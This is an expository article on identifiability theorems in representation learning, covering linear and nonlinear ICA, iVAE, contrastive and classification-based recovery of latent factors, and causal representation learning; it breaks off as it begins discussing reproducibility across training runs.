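# How identifiability theorems in representation learning are interpreted

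## What an identifiability theorem says

Representation learning is the part of machine learning that studies how a model, usually a neural network, turns raw data such as images or text into numbers that other computations can use. The vector of internal numbers that a trained model computes from an input is its *representation* of that input. Two copies of one network that start from different random settings usually end up with different internal numbers, even if they perform equally well. Some of these differences are trivial. For example, swapping two neurons together with their connections changes only the order of the numbers. An identifiability theorem gives conditions under which the representations of optimally trained models can differ only in ways that the theorem specifies.

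Such theorems matter most to people who fit a model to find something out. *Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) lists robotics, neuroimaging, genomics and climate science among the fields that use methods with identifiability guarantees, and sees a shared interest among them in inferring the correct mechanism behind the data. If a hidden quantity could take quite different values without changing the data, there is little point in interpreting the value one fitted model gives it.

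### The parts of a theorem

The underlying idea comes from statistics. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions P_θ, one for each value of the parameters θ. In the definition that Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give, the model is identifiable if

P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂,

so that no two parameter values yield the same distribution of observations. Their illustration is a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, endless tosses reveal it, and the model is identifiable. Now suppose that a computer simulates the coin. It draws a hidden number z from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it prints "heads" whenever z is at least 0. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 produces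 exactly the same pattern of tosses as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, and no number of tosses will separate them. The fault lies in the model, so a cleverer way of estimating μ and σ would not help.

The hidden number z is a *latent variable*, or factor, which is an unobserved quantity assumed to have helped produce the data. Theorems about neural networks often involve latent variables too, and they follow the same logic as the coin example with a few more parts. They start from a model class, the set of functions that the network can compute as its parameters vary, and an objective, the loss that training minimises. They apply only to models that reach the minimum on unlimited data. They also make assumptions about the network, the data or both. Many assume a *data-generating process*, a mechanism that turns latent variables into observed data, much as rendering software turns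 an object's shape, colour and position into a picture. The last part is an *equivalence class*, the set of representations that the theorem does not distinguish between.

Theorems use an equivalence class because exact uniqueness can rarely be proved. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, put two parameter values in the same class whenever they give the same distribution of data. They call a model strongly identifiable if every class has a single member. The earlier nonlinear results they survey all establish only weak identifiability, because some non-trivial freedom remains. The strength of a theorem therefore depends heavily on the size of its equivalence class, and a claim that a representation "is identifiable" means little unless the class is also stated.

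Three sizes of equivalence class are common in identifiability theorems. Let f(x) and g(x) be the representations that two optimal models compute from the same input x, each a vector of D numbers. A theorem establishes *linear* identifiability, one of the three, if it proves that g(x) = A f(x) for some invertible matrix A that is the same for every input. Each coordinate of g may be a weighted sum of all the coordinates of f. For example, if two coordinates of f are an object's horizontal and vertical position, two coordinates of g may be their sum and difference.

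Under *blockwise* identifiability, the coordinates fall into groups, and each group in g is an invertible function of the matching group in f alone. Colour is one example, which Reizinger and colleagues use to introduce equivalence classes in general. Red, green and blue intensities describe the same colours as hue, saturation and brightness, and a picture gives no reason to prefer either scheme. A blockwise theorem could guarantee that a model separates colour from position without determining which colour scheme it uses.

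In *elementwise* identifiability, every group has one member. Each coordinate of g is an invertible function of a single coordinate of f, though the order may differ: g_i(x) = h_i(f_π(i)(x)), where π reorders the coordinates and each h_i is invertible. One model might encode a square's size as its width and another as its area, but neither would mix size with position.

Neither linear nor elementwise identifiability implies the other. A linear change can mix coordinates, while an elementwise change applies a possibly nonlinear function h_i to each coordinate separately. The elementwise class is contained in the linear one only when each h_i just multiplies by a constant.

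Whether a leftover change is harmless depends on how the representation is used. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a task identifiable if its result is the same for every member of the equivalence class. Fitting a linear classifier on top of the representation gives the same result after a linear change, since the classifier's weights can absorb the matrix A. Labeling the seventeenth coordinate "brightness" does not, because A can mix that coordinate with the others.

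### Two factors and a rotation

The smallest interesting case has two factors. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent, and turn the axes by 45 degrees:

r₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2,  r₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2.

Suppose first that both factors are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the origin. Rotation doesn't change that distance, so r₁ and r₂ are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A model with r₁ and r₂ as its factors, and the mixing rule adjusted to match, gives the same distribution of observations, so the factors are not identifiable. Statisticians have long known this as the "factor rotation" problem of factor analysis, the classical method for explaining many measurements by a few Gaussian factors.

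Counting parameters gives a rough sense of why. Apart from its mean, a two-dimensional Gaussian has three parameters, two variances and a covariance, while the matrix that mixes two factors into two measurements has four unknown entries.

Now let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. Plotted against each other, they fill a square, which the rotation turns into a diamond. The rotated components are still uncorrelated, because the average of r₁r₂ is half the difference between the averages of s₂² and s₁², which are equal. But r₁ and r₂ are no longer independent, because the range of r₂ depends on the value of r₁. The largest value of r₁ is √2, which it reaches only at the corner where s₁ = s₂ = 1, and there r₂ must be 0. When r₁ is 0, r₂ can lie anywhere between −√2 and √2. A researcher who requires independent components can therefore reject the rotated axes, and the same holds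 for every rotation that does not map the square onto itself.

This is the idea of linear independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods that look for statistically independent components in data. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, set it against principal component analysis, the standard method for finding uncorrelated directions, which imposes independence only up to second order. Principal component analysis cannot distinguish the square from the diamond, since both have uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance. Comon's uniqueness result covers data that are a noiseless, invertible linear mixture of independent components, at most one of them Gaussian. Any other linear decomposition into equally independent components then differs from the original only in order, sign and scale. (Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the mathematics to work by Darmois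 and Skitovich in the 1950s.)

This example has all the parts of an identifiability theorem. The model class consists of invertible linear maps, and the method minimises an objective that measures dependence between the components. The assumptions are independence, non-Gaussianity and linear mixing. The equivalence class is narrow and elementwise, and there is no sensible way to shrink it further. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object's horizontal position, which could equally well run from left to right or from right to left.

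Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof that shows exactly where the Gaussian fails. Suppose that s and x = As both have independent components. Once all components are rescaled to unit variance, A can only be a rotation or reflection. Because the coordinates of x are independent, the logarithm of its density is a sum of functions of one coordinate each, so all its mixed second derivatives are zero. In terms of s, this means that A D Aᵀ must be diagonal at every point, where D is the diagonal matrix of second derivatives of the log densities of the components of s.

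For Gaussians these second derivatives are constant and equal, so D is a multiple of the identity matrix and A D Aᵀ is diagonal for every rotation A. For non-Gaussian components they vary, so the entries of D all differ at some point. At that point, A D Aᵀ is diagonal only if A only reorders coordinates and flips signs. This form of the argument requires smooth densities, which the uniform distribution lacks, but Hyvärinen and colleagues note that with small changes it also works for the Fourier transforms of the densities.

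An informal explanation is that adding independent variables tends to make the result look more Gaussian. In the example, the uniform factors have flat densities, while r₁, which is a sum, has a tent-shaped density that is closer to a Gaussian. The original components are the directions in which the data look least Gaussian, and many ICA algorithms search for those directions.

### Why nonlinear models lose the guarantee

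Neural networks compute nonlinear functions, and once the mixing can be any nonlinear function, independence no longer singles anything out. The reason is a simple construction. Take any two continuous measurements x₁ and x₂, however strongly related, and let F be the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a variable is at most a certain value. Form

u₁ = F(x₁),  u₂ = F(x₂ given x₁).

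If x₁ is a person's height and x₂ is their weight, then u₁ is their percentile for height and u₂ is their percentile for weight among people of exactly that height. A percentile is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 by construction. Because the weight percentile is uniform within every group of people of equal height, it is independent of height. So u₁ and u₂ are independent and uniform even though height and weight are not independent, and u₁ and u₂ together still determine both measurements.

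The choice of height as the starting point was arbitrary. Starting with weight, or any other function of the two, such as body mass index, gives a different pair of independent components. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this an "absurd case" in which any observed variable would count as an independent component if judged by independence alone. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit the construction to Darmois (1952). *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998; journal version 1999) shows how to build parametrised families of solutions. It also finds that without limits on the mixing functions there are always infinitely many solutions, which differ in more than the trivial ways of the linear case.

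Non-Gaussianity does not help either, as the diamond shows. For a given r₁, the component r₂ is uniform between −(√2 − |r₁|) and √2 − |r₁|. Define

v₁ = 2F(r₁) − 1,  v₂ = r₂/(√2 − |r₁|).

The variables v₁ and v₂ are independent and uniform on [−1, 1], so the pair (v₁, v₂) has the same distribution as (s₁, s₂), and the test that ruled out the diamond cannot rule out this pair. Yet v₁ is a function of s₁ + s₂, and v₂ also depends on both factors.

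In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) applied the point to disentanglement, the aim of learning a representation in which each coordinate tracks one factor of variation in the data. They proved that for any latent variables z with at least two independent components, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z while every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. One such function transforms each component into a standard Gaussian, rotates the result so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones, and then reverses the first transformation. The rotation leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so f(z) has the same distribution as z.

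Any data that z could have produced could also have come from f(z). A method that uses only the data therefore cannot determine which of the two produced it, and a representation that is disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to f(z). The follow-up *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that infinite data would not change this. It also notes that the result is limited to arbitrary data-generating processes and does not account for structure that real ones may have. A particular method may well favour z over f(z) on a particular dataset, but the theorem implies that something other than the data's distribution and the independence of the factors must then be responsible.

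Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that variational autoencoders, popular deep generative models that learn to compress data into latent variables and reconstruct it, typically assume Gaussian latent variables. This assumption adds the old rotation problem to the nonlinear one.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy give a general account of where this freedom comes from. A change of latent variables cannot be detected from the data only if it meets two conditions. It must turn one permitted latent distribution into another, and the permitted mixing functions must be able to compensate for it. A repair therefore has to make the unwanted changes fail at least one condition. Factor analysis fixes the latent distribution as the standard Gaussian and allows linear functions, so only rotations and reflections meet both conditions. Linear ICA allows any independent non-Gaussian components, so it permits changes of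 scale, which factor analysis excludes, but it excludes general rotations. If the mixing functions can be any nonlinear functions, the second condition excludes no changes, and independence alone excludes too few to make the latent variables identifiable.

Later theorems tighten one condition or the other, and the stronger assumption yields a smaller equivalence class. Many add side information such as class labels or time indexes, which *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) describes as the source of the recent breakthroughs. Others restrict the functions, for instance by requiring sparse links between latent and observed variables.

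### Same representation, or the right one

So far two different guarantees have travelled under one name. A theorem might guarantee that all optimal models have the same representation, or that all of them have a particular representation, the one that matches the latent variables behind the data. Nelson and colleagues separate the two. Take all the parameter settings that minimise the expected loss, and let H be a group of transformations, such as the invertible linear ones. The representation is *statistically identifiable* up to H if any two of these settings, θ and θ′, satisfy

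f_θ = h ∘ f_θ′ for some h in H.

That is, one model's representation becomes the other's after a permitted transformation. The definition makes no mention of where the data came from. (Their own version also tolerates a bounded error, which turns identifiability into near-identifiability.)

*Structural identifiability* adds a target. Let u(x) be the value of the latent variables under which the observation x is most probable. The model structurally identifies u up to H if every minimiser θ satisfies

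h ∘ f_θ = u for some h in H.

Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If permitted transformations map two models' representations to u, then applying the first model's transformation followed by the inverse of the second's converts the first representation into the second. The converse does not hold. Suppose that y is x² plus noise, with x uniform on [0, 1], and that analysts fit straight lines by least squares. With enough data, they all arrive at the line y = x − 1/6. The slope and intercept are statistically identifiable, but nobody has found the parabola. Nelson and colleagues use misspecified regression (a case in which the real process lies outside the class of models) to make this point. They add that the straight line nearest to the true curve is itself a fact about the data-generating process, and the analysts did find that line. Models may thus agree on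 something real about the source of the data that is not what anyone set out to recover.

Nelson and colleagues trace the separate histories of the two senses. The statistical sense appears in Casella and Berger's standard textbook, *Statistical Inference*, where a parameter is identifiable if distinct values correspond to distinct distributions. The structural sense comes from econometrics. In 1950 Koopmans and Reiersøl asked whether only one structure in a model could have generated a given distribution of observed variables. Their question presupposes that the model contains the true structure, which is hard to reconcile with the statisticians' saying that all models are wrong, and they acknowledged that their notion differed from the statistical one. Judea Pearl followed the econometric tradition in 1995 when he defined a causal effect as identifiable if the distribution of the observed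 variables and an assumed causal graph determine it uniquely.

Work on ICA blurred the distinction between the two senses. Comon's theorem is, on its face, a statement about uniqueness, so it belongs to the statistical kind. But data that are not a linear mixture of independent components may have no decomposition into independent components at all. The uniqueness claim in linear ICA therefore has content mainly when the assumed data-generating process is the real one, and in that case the method finds the original components. This is why ICA researchers could use one word for both senses without much harm. Doing so is riskier with neural networks, because a network can have a perfectly reproducible representation of data that no one believes it models correctly.

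Reizinger and colleagues make a similar distinction in different terms. *Absolute* identifiability relates a family of trained models, such as the same network trained from several random starts, to the ground truth. *Relative* identifiability relates trained models only to each other. The two pairs of terms match closely but not perfectly. Relative identifiability can compare two different networks, each at the optimum of its own loss, whereas statistical identifiability compares optimal versions of a single model. Absolute identifiability, as Nelson and colleagues understand it, requires the data-generating process to match the model, so the straight-line regression does not satisfy it, although structural identifiability can still hold there for the nearest line.

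These definitions establish what a theorem guarantees, but not what one can conclude from it about a real model. On one reading, an identifiability theorem shows that a trained model recovers the factors that actually generated its data. Xi and Bloem-Reddy observe that authors usually justify identifiability by the hope of recovering these factors, and that this requires a philosophical commitment to the factors being objectively real, as well as the belief that the model contains the true distribution. On a weaker reading, the theorem shows only that independently trained models learn the same representation, whether or not it matches anything in the world. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks also use identifiability as a reason to think that a learned feature's meaning is stable enough to interpret.

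## The first reading: the model recovers the factors that generated the data

Researchers in nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning claim that training can recover the factors that generated the data. Nonlinear ICA extends independent component analysis to nonlinear mixing. Causal representation learning is the search for latent variables that influence one another, as the temperature outdoors influences the temperature in a room. Researchers in both fields accept that independence alone cannot identify the factors of a nonlinear mixture, so they compare data from several conditions.

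Suppose that an invertible function g turns the factors z into an observation x = g(z). Suppose also that the distribution of the factors differs between two conditions, such as two stretches of a recording or two classes of image, while g stays the same. In each condition the density of x is the density of z times a correction for how much g stretches or squeezes space near z. The correction depends only on g, so it cancels from the ratio:

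p(x | condition 1) / p(x | condition 0) = p(z | condition 1) / p(z | condition 0).

With enough data from both conditions, one can estimate the left side without knowing g, and the right side depends only on the factors. Data from a single condition provide no such ratio. Most of the proof of such a theorem is spent showing that the available ratios vary enough to determine z.

### Factors that change with time or a label

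Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to variational autoencoders in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. A good fit to the observations does not by itself determine such a model's latent variables, so they added an observed variable u, such as a time index or class label, and made the distribution of the latent variables depend on it.

The process they assume has n factors and produces observations by

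x = f(z) + ε,

where ε is independent noise and f can be any injective function, meaning that it never sends two different values of z to the same point. For any one value of u, the factors are independent of each other, and each has a density of the form

log p(z_i | u) = log Q_i(z_i) − log Z_i(u) + Σ_j λ_ij(u) T_ij(z_i),

with k terms in the sum. (Statisticians call this an exponential family.) The functions T_ij are the same for every u, and only their weights λ_ij(u) change, along with the constant Z_i(u) that makes the density integrate to 1. A Gaussian factor with mean 0 and a changing variance needs one term, with T(z) = z². If its mean changes too, it needs two, with z and z².

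The theorem requires that f be injective, that the Fourier transform of the noise be zero only on a negligible set, and that the functions T_ij be differentiable almost everywhere and linearly independent. The last two conditions are technical. The main condition is that u must take at least nk + 1 distinct values u₀, u₁, …, u_nk such that the nk vectors λ(u_l) − λ(u₀) are linearly independent.

Two Gaussian factors with mean 0 can't be recovered if the variance of one is always twice the variance of the other. After rescaling, their variances are equal at every moment, so their joint distribution is always round and the rotation problem of factor analysis remains, however long the recording lasts. Khemakhem and colleagues give variances of u and u² as a case that works. The joint distribution is then round at u = 1 but stretched along the factors' own axes at other values of u, so a rotated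 pair of axes would show a correlation there.

Under these conditions, any two parameter settings (f, T, λ) and (f̃, T̃, λ̃) that give the same distribution of x for every u satisfy

T(f⁻¹(x)) = A T̃(f̃⁻¹(x)) + c

for some invertible matrix A and constant vector c. The proof first removes the noise. Adding independent noise multiplies the Fourier transform of a density by the transform of the noise, so one can divide that out and conclude that the noise-free densities are equal as well. The logarithm of each noise-free density contains terms that depend only on x, including the stretching correction, terms that depend only on u, and the products of λ and T. Subtracting the equation for u₀ from the equations for the other values of u eliminates everything that depends only on x. What remains is a system of nk linear equations,

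Lᵀ T(f⁻¹(x)) = L̃ᵀ T̃(f̃⁻¹(x)) + b,

where the columns of L are the differences λ(u_l) − λ(u₀). The condition on u makes L invertible, so the system has the stated solution. A last step uses the independence of the T_ij to show that A is invertible too.

The factors may still be mixed, since A can combine all the functions T_ij. Two further theorems remove the mixing, one for k ≥ 2 if f and the T_ij are smooth enough, and one for k = 1 if T is not monotonic (for example, z²). Each learned factor is then a function of a single true factor, which is the elementwise equivalence class. Gaussian factors whose means change while their variances stay fixed are an exception. Rotating them gives another set of independent Gaussians with different means, so A cannot be reduced to a reordering.

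Khemakhem and colleagues define identifiability in the statistical sense, as a relation between parameter settings of one family of models. Recovering the true factors requires a further assumption, that some setting θ* in the family generated the data. A perfectly fitted model then gives the same distribution as θ*, so by the theorem it is equivalent to θ*, and its factors match the true ones up to the transformation that the theorem leaves undetermined.

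In a simulation, the researcher can make sure that the process generating the data belongs to the model class. Khemakhem and colleagues generated five factors whose distributions changed across 40 time segments, mixed them with a random neural network, and trained their model, iVAE, on the result. They paired each true factor with the learned factor that best matched it and averaged the correlations. iVAE scored above 95%, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants from the disentanglement literature did not recover the factors.

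### Pairs of related observations

Contrastive learning needs no labels or time index. It trains an encoder f, the network that computes the representation, on positive pairs, which are typically two altered versions of one photograph. Training pulls the representations of a pair together and pushes those of unrelated observations apart. In a widely used version called InfoNCE, the loss for a positive pair x and x̃ and M unrelated observations x₁, …, x_M is

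−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) + Σ_i exp(f(x)·f(x_i)/τ) ) ],

where τ is a constant. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that minimising this loss recovers the factors if the data come from a particular kind of process.

In that process, the N factors form a point z on the unit sphere, with all points equally likely, and an injective function g turns z into x. The other member of a positive pair comes from a nearby point z̃, which follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution around z, with density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). This is roughly a Gaussian wrapped onto a sphere, so z̃ varies equally in all directions around z and stays closer to z when κ is large. For photographs, the alterations must therefore change every combination of factors to the same degree.

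The theorem is that if a differentiable encoder f minimises the loss as M goes to infinity, and its outputs lie on a sphere of suitable radius, then h(z) = f(g(z)) equals z up to a rotation or reflection and a constant factor. The function h gives the learned representation in terms of the true factors. The proof has three steps.

First, with infinitely many unrelated observations, the loss becomes the cross-entropy between the real distribution of z̃ around z and a distribution that the encoder defines, q(z̃ | z) ∝ exp(h(z̃)·h(z)/τ). This step requires every z to be equally likely, because otherwise the average over the data that the unrelated observations contribute would not be the normalising constant of q. Second, cross-entropy is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so h(z)·h(z̃) must be proportional to z·z̃ for every pair of points. The encoder therefore preserves all angles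 between factor vectors. Third, a function that preserves dot products up to a constant factor must be linear. It sends the coordinate axes e₁, …, e_N to perpendicular vectors h(e₁), …, h(e_N) of equal length, and the dot products of h(z) with these vectors are proportional to the coordinates of z, so h(z) = z₁h(e₁) + … + z_N h(e_N).

The rotation remains because the assumptions don't distinguish one direction on the sphere from another. Zimmermann and colleagues also prove a version for factors that fill a convex region such as a box. If the density of z̃ falls off with a non-Euclidean distance from z, such as the sum of the absolute differences in each factor, and the loss uses the same distance, then only reordering, sign flips and rescaling remain. As with the square and the diamond in linear ICA, the axes can be identified from a shape with corners but not from a round one.

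They tested the result on ten simulated factors. In the setting that met every assumption, a linear function of the learned representation explained 99.4% of the variance in the true factors, against 67% for the raw observations. The figure stayed above 98% in eleven settings that violated at least one assumption, which strongly supports the view that the theorem is more than a mathematical curiosity. The model recovered individual factors less reliably. With an unbounded space and a Gaussian on either side of the comparison, the correlation score fell to between 44% and 60%. Even linear recovery failed when the factors as a whole were more tightly clustered than the members of a pair, because related and unrelated observations then look alike.

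All of this evidence comes from data with known factors. Zimmermann and colleagues note that nobody has access to the true factors of natural photographs, so they built a set of rendered 3D scenes to test more realistic images.

### Ordinary classification

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to standard supervised classification. If the paper is right, networks trained only to name the object in a picture may also recover the object's size and position.

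The assumed process again places the d factors on a sphere. Each class c has a fixed unit vector v_c. The process generates each observation by picking a class uniformly at random, drawing z from a von Mises-Fisher distribution around v_c, and applying a continuous injective function g to z. The differences between the class vectors must span the whole space, which requires at least d + 1 classes. The network consists of a continuous encoder f with d outputs and a linear final layer that gives class c the score β w_c·f(x). The theorem is that if the network minimises the cross-entropy loss, then h(z) = f(g(z)) is a linear function of z.

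The proof is short. Cross-entropy is at its minimum only if the network's predicted probabilities equal the true probability of each class given the observation. Since all classes are equally common, the ratio of the true probabilities of classes a and b is the ratio of their densities at z, which is exp(κ(v_a − v_b)·z). The ratio of the predicted probabilities is exp(β(w_a − w_b)·h(z)). Taking logarithms gives

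β (w_a − w_b)·h(z) = κ (v_a − v_b)·z

for every pair of classes. Because the differences v_a − v_b span the space, these equations determine z as a linear function of h(z), say z = B h(z). B is a square matrix whose outputs include the whole sphere, so it has an inverse, and h(z) = B⁻¹z.

A few coarse labels can reveal continuous quantities because the probabilities of the labels vary continuously from one input to another. Two pictures may both show dogs, but one might have a 2% chance of showing a wolf and the other 10%. Enough such probabilities locate a picture precisely among the classes. A network with perfect accuracy can therefore still fall short of what the theorem requires if its probabilities are wrong.

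The labels do not have to mean anything to people. Reizinger and colleagues first prove their result for DIET, a method in which every training example is its own class and altered copies of the example share its label. At the optimum, the final-layer vectors of all examples from one underlying class coincide. Supervised classification is the special case in which people supply the class labels. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that an almost arbitrary classification task is enough to recover the factors up to a linear transformation, and they offer this to explain why researchers so often find interpretable quantities encoded linearly in neural networks.

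Their simulations support this in low dimensions. With 5 factors and 100 classes, a linear function of the learned representation explained 99.8% of the variance in the true factors. With 10 factors the figure was 97.2%, and with 20 it was 82.1%. When they raised κ from 10 to 50, which packs the examples more tightly around the class vectors, it fell to 65.5%. All of these simulations met the theorem's assumptions, so the shortfall must come from finite data or imperfect training. Reizinger and colleagues tentatively attribute it to the crowding of examples around class centres. The proof also suggests that the log ratios on which recovery depends are hard to estimate when classes barely overlap, because nearly all true probabilities are then close to 0 or 1. Two other simulations violated the assumption about the distribution. Using a Gaussian instead barely changed the score (99.6%), while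 a Laplace distribution lowered it to 85.4%.

They then trained networks to predict only the object category in five image collections for which the other factors are also recorded. In the Shapes 3D collection, object size decoded linearly from a convolutional network, the usual architecture for images, had a correlation of 0.99 with the true size, compared with 0.21 when decoded from the pixels. For photographs of a real robotic arm, the correlations for horizontal and vertical position were 0.83 and 0.71, compared with 0.14 and 0.44 from the pixels. Finally, they used two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to try to decode properties that human annotators had noted, such as whether the object was unusually dark. Most properties could be decoded significantly above chance, though some could be decoded even from an untrained network or the pixels.

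These results are weaker than the theorem in one respect. The theorem implies that the entire representation is a linear function of the factors, whereas successful decoding shows only that some linear combination of the outputs tracks, for example, an object's size. The convolutional network had 512 outputs, far more than the number of factors, and decoding does not show what else they contain. Reizinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the annotated properties are probably not the true latent variables of photographs.

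### Interventions and causal variables

The theorems for contrastive learning and classification do not describe how factors influence each other, and iVAE requires factors that are independent for each value of u. Many quantities of scientific interest do not meet this requirement. Let V₁ be the temperature outdoors and V₂ the temperature in a room, which depends on V₁ and on an independent influence U₂, such as the number of people at home. Someone who sees only complicated sensor readings could explain them equally well by V₁ and V₂ or by V₁ and U₂, since either pair determines the other. The second pair is independent, so a search for independent components would select it, and the room temperature would not appear among the factors.

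Interventions can separate the two explanations. An intervention on V₂ is *perfect* if it cuts V₂ off from its causes, as when a thermostat keeps the room at temperatures unrelated to the weather. An imperfect intervention, such as inviting guests, may change only U₂. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) explains that imperfect interventions of this sort cannot rule out either explanation, and therefore uses perfect ones.

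Their main theorem for any number n of causal variables V₁, …, V_n assumes an acyclic graph G of direct influences. Each variable has a mechanism, which is its distribution conditional on its direct causes. The assumptions are:

- The investigator knows n. The observations are X = f(V), where f is invertible and differentiable in both directions, and f is the same in every environment (that is, in every dataset).
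- The variables have no conditional independences except those that G implies. This condition, known as faithfulness, rules out influences that exactly cancel.
- All densities are continuously differentiable and have full support on ℝⁿ.
- For every variable V_i, at least one pair of environments comes from two different perfect interventions on V_i alone. All other mechanisms stay the same. The investigator knows which environments form a pair but not which variable a pair targets.
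- If p̃_i and p̂_i are the densities of V_i under the two interventions, the derivative of p̂_i/p̃_i is nonzero everywhere.

For any encoder h and graph G′ that account for the data under the same assumptions, the theorem guarantees that each coordinate of h(X) is an invertible, smooth function of exactly one V_i, and that G′ is G with its nodes relabelled to match.

The proof again relies on ratios. The two environments in a pair differ only in the density of V_i, so dividing one density of X by the other cancels the other mechanisms and the stretching correction, and leaves a function of V_i alone. If V_i is Gaussian with variance 1 and the interventions give it means of 0 and 1, for example, the logarithm of the ratio is v_i − ½, which determines V_i. In general the investigator does not know the densities and learns only that the ratio is some strictly monotonic function of V_i. In the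 candidate explanation, the same ratio must be a function of a single coordinate of h(X), so V_i and that coordinate determine each other. The graph follows from faithfulness, because if V_i directly influences V_j, the two remain dependent after an intervention on V_i, and a graph without that arrow would wrongly imply that they are independent.

With two causal variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues need only one dataset without interventions and one perfect intervention on each variable, but they also assume that the original and altered mechanisms are not finely tuned to each other. They conjecture that one intervention per variable also suffices for n > 2 variables, but a proof would have to exclude n! − 1 ways of attributing the interventions to the wrong variables.

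They checked the two-variable theorem on 50 simulated processes, fitting a separate model for each choice of graph and intervention targets. The correct choice usually gave the best fit to held-out data, and only correctly specified models recovered the causal variables. But searching through all graphs and targets quickly becomes infeasible as the number of variables grows, so the experiment demonstrates the principle on two variables and does not provide a practical method.

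### Brain recordings and dynamical systems

Khemakhem and colleagues applied iVAE to functional MRI recordings of the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, to find out which regions influence which. The observations are the measured activity of each region, and the factors are the independent disturbances behind that activity. If region 1 drives region 2, then x₁ = f₁(n₁) and x₂ = f₂(x₁, n₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the activities and n₁ and n₂ are the disturbances, so x₁ should be independent of n₂, whereas x₂ should depend on both disturbances. One can therefore recover the disturbances with nonlinear ICA and infer the direction of influence from a series of independence tests.

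Anatomy provides a partial check, because some regions have no direct connection. The network of influences that iVAE produced had two anatomically impossible links, both of which corresponded to indirect effects through other regions. An earlier method, time-contrastive learning, which trains a classifier to tell time segments apart, also produced impossible links, but indirect effects could not explain them. This favours iVAE, but it cannot confirm that the recovered disturbances are the real ones, because anatomy can only rule links out.

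This reading works better when a scientist already knows what the factors are. *Embed and Emulate* (2022) uses the theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues to estimate the parameters of dynamical systems from their behaviour. The parameters are the factors, and the system is the function that turns them into observations. The theorem leaves a linear transformation undetermined, but a linear regression layer on top of the encoder can learn to undo it. Adding this layer made training converge faster and improved the estimates.

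### What recovery would support, and on what condition

All these claims about recovery have the same conditional form. If the real process belongs to the class that the theorem assumes, and the trained model minimises its objective on unlimited data, then the model's representation matches the true factors up to the stated equivalence class. The proofs establish this conditional but provide no evidence that either condition holds for a particular brain, climate or collection of photographs.

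If both clauses are true, a scientist could use a trained network to measure quantities that no sensor records directly. If those quantities are causal variables, the scientist could also compare the strength of an influence across experiments, since von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that a standard information-theoretic measure of causal influence is the same for every member of the equivalence class. A change in that strength would then indicate a change in the underlying mechanism.

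The model can predict the effects of interventions only in part. The scale of each learned variable is arbitrary, so von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that exact outcomes cannot be predicted. In the house example, a model could represent the room's temperature on a scale from −3 to 3 and predict how the sensors would respond if that value were set to 2. But the theorem does not determine which value corresponds to 20 degrees. A few thermometer readings would supply that missing information.

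Recovery would also help a model adapt to new conditions. If a change in the environment alters one mechanism and leaves the others intact, a model that represents the mechanisms separately needs to relearn only that one. With linear recovery, a classifier needs only a new final layer for a new task that depends linearly on the factors. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore consider linear recovery sufficient for many practical purposes.

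The assumptions about the process that generates the data are less plausible than they first appear. Reizinger and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover an object's orientation, because the set of all 3D rotations has a different shape from a sphere, and that their result for supervised learning does not cover classes of unequal frequency. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed in print that the iVAE theorem covered discrete observations. They later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim, although their experiments suggest that recovery may be possible with discrete observations too.

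Defenders of the first reading have reasonable replies. The theorems assume almost nothing about the mixing function, which is the part of the process scientists usually know least about. In simulations, recovery often works even when an assumption is false. Experimenters can also make some of the assumptions true in a laboratory. For example, von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that running the same experimental setup with different settings could produce pairs of interventions on one unknown target.

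A model can appear to perform well without satisfying the optimality clause. Khemakhem and colleagues constructed data in which one observed variable was enough to tell the time segments apart. Time-contrastive learning classified the segments accurately without unmixing the factors, although in theory a perfect classifier with unlimited data would have to recover them.

Even if both clauses hold, "the true factors" means the factors of the assumed class. Suppose that only the weather and the number of people at home change. The conditions of the iVAE theorem can then hold with V₁ and U₂ as the factors, and the model would recover the outdoor temperature and the effect of the occupants. The room temperature is as real as either, but the model would have no coordinate for it, and only someone who knew that a thermostat could control it would have a reason to look for such a coordinate.

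## The second reading: independently trained models learn the same representation

A researcher doesn't need to believe in true factors to ask whether a retrained network has the same representation as the original. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) answered this question for a large family of models in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. They wanted representations to be reproducible, so that training runs on the same data with different random starts would give roughly the same result, and one copy could replace another in later work.

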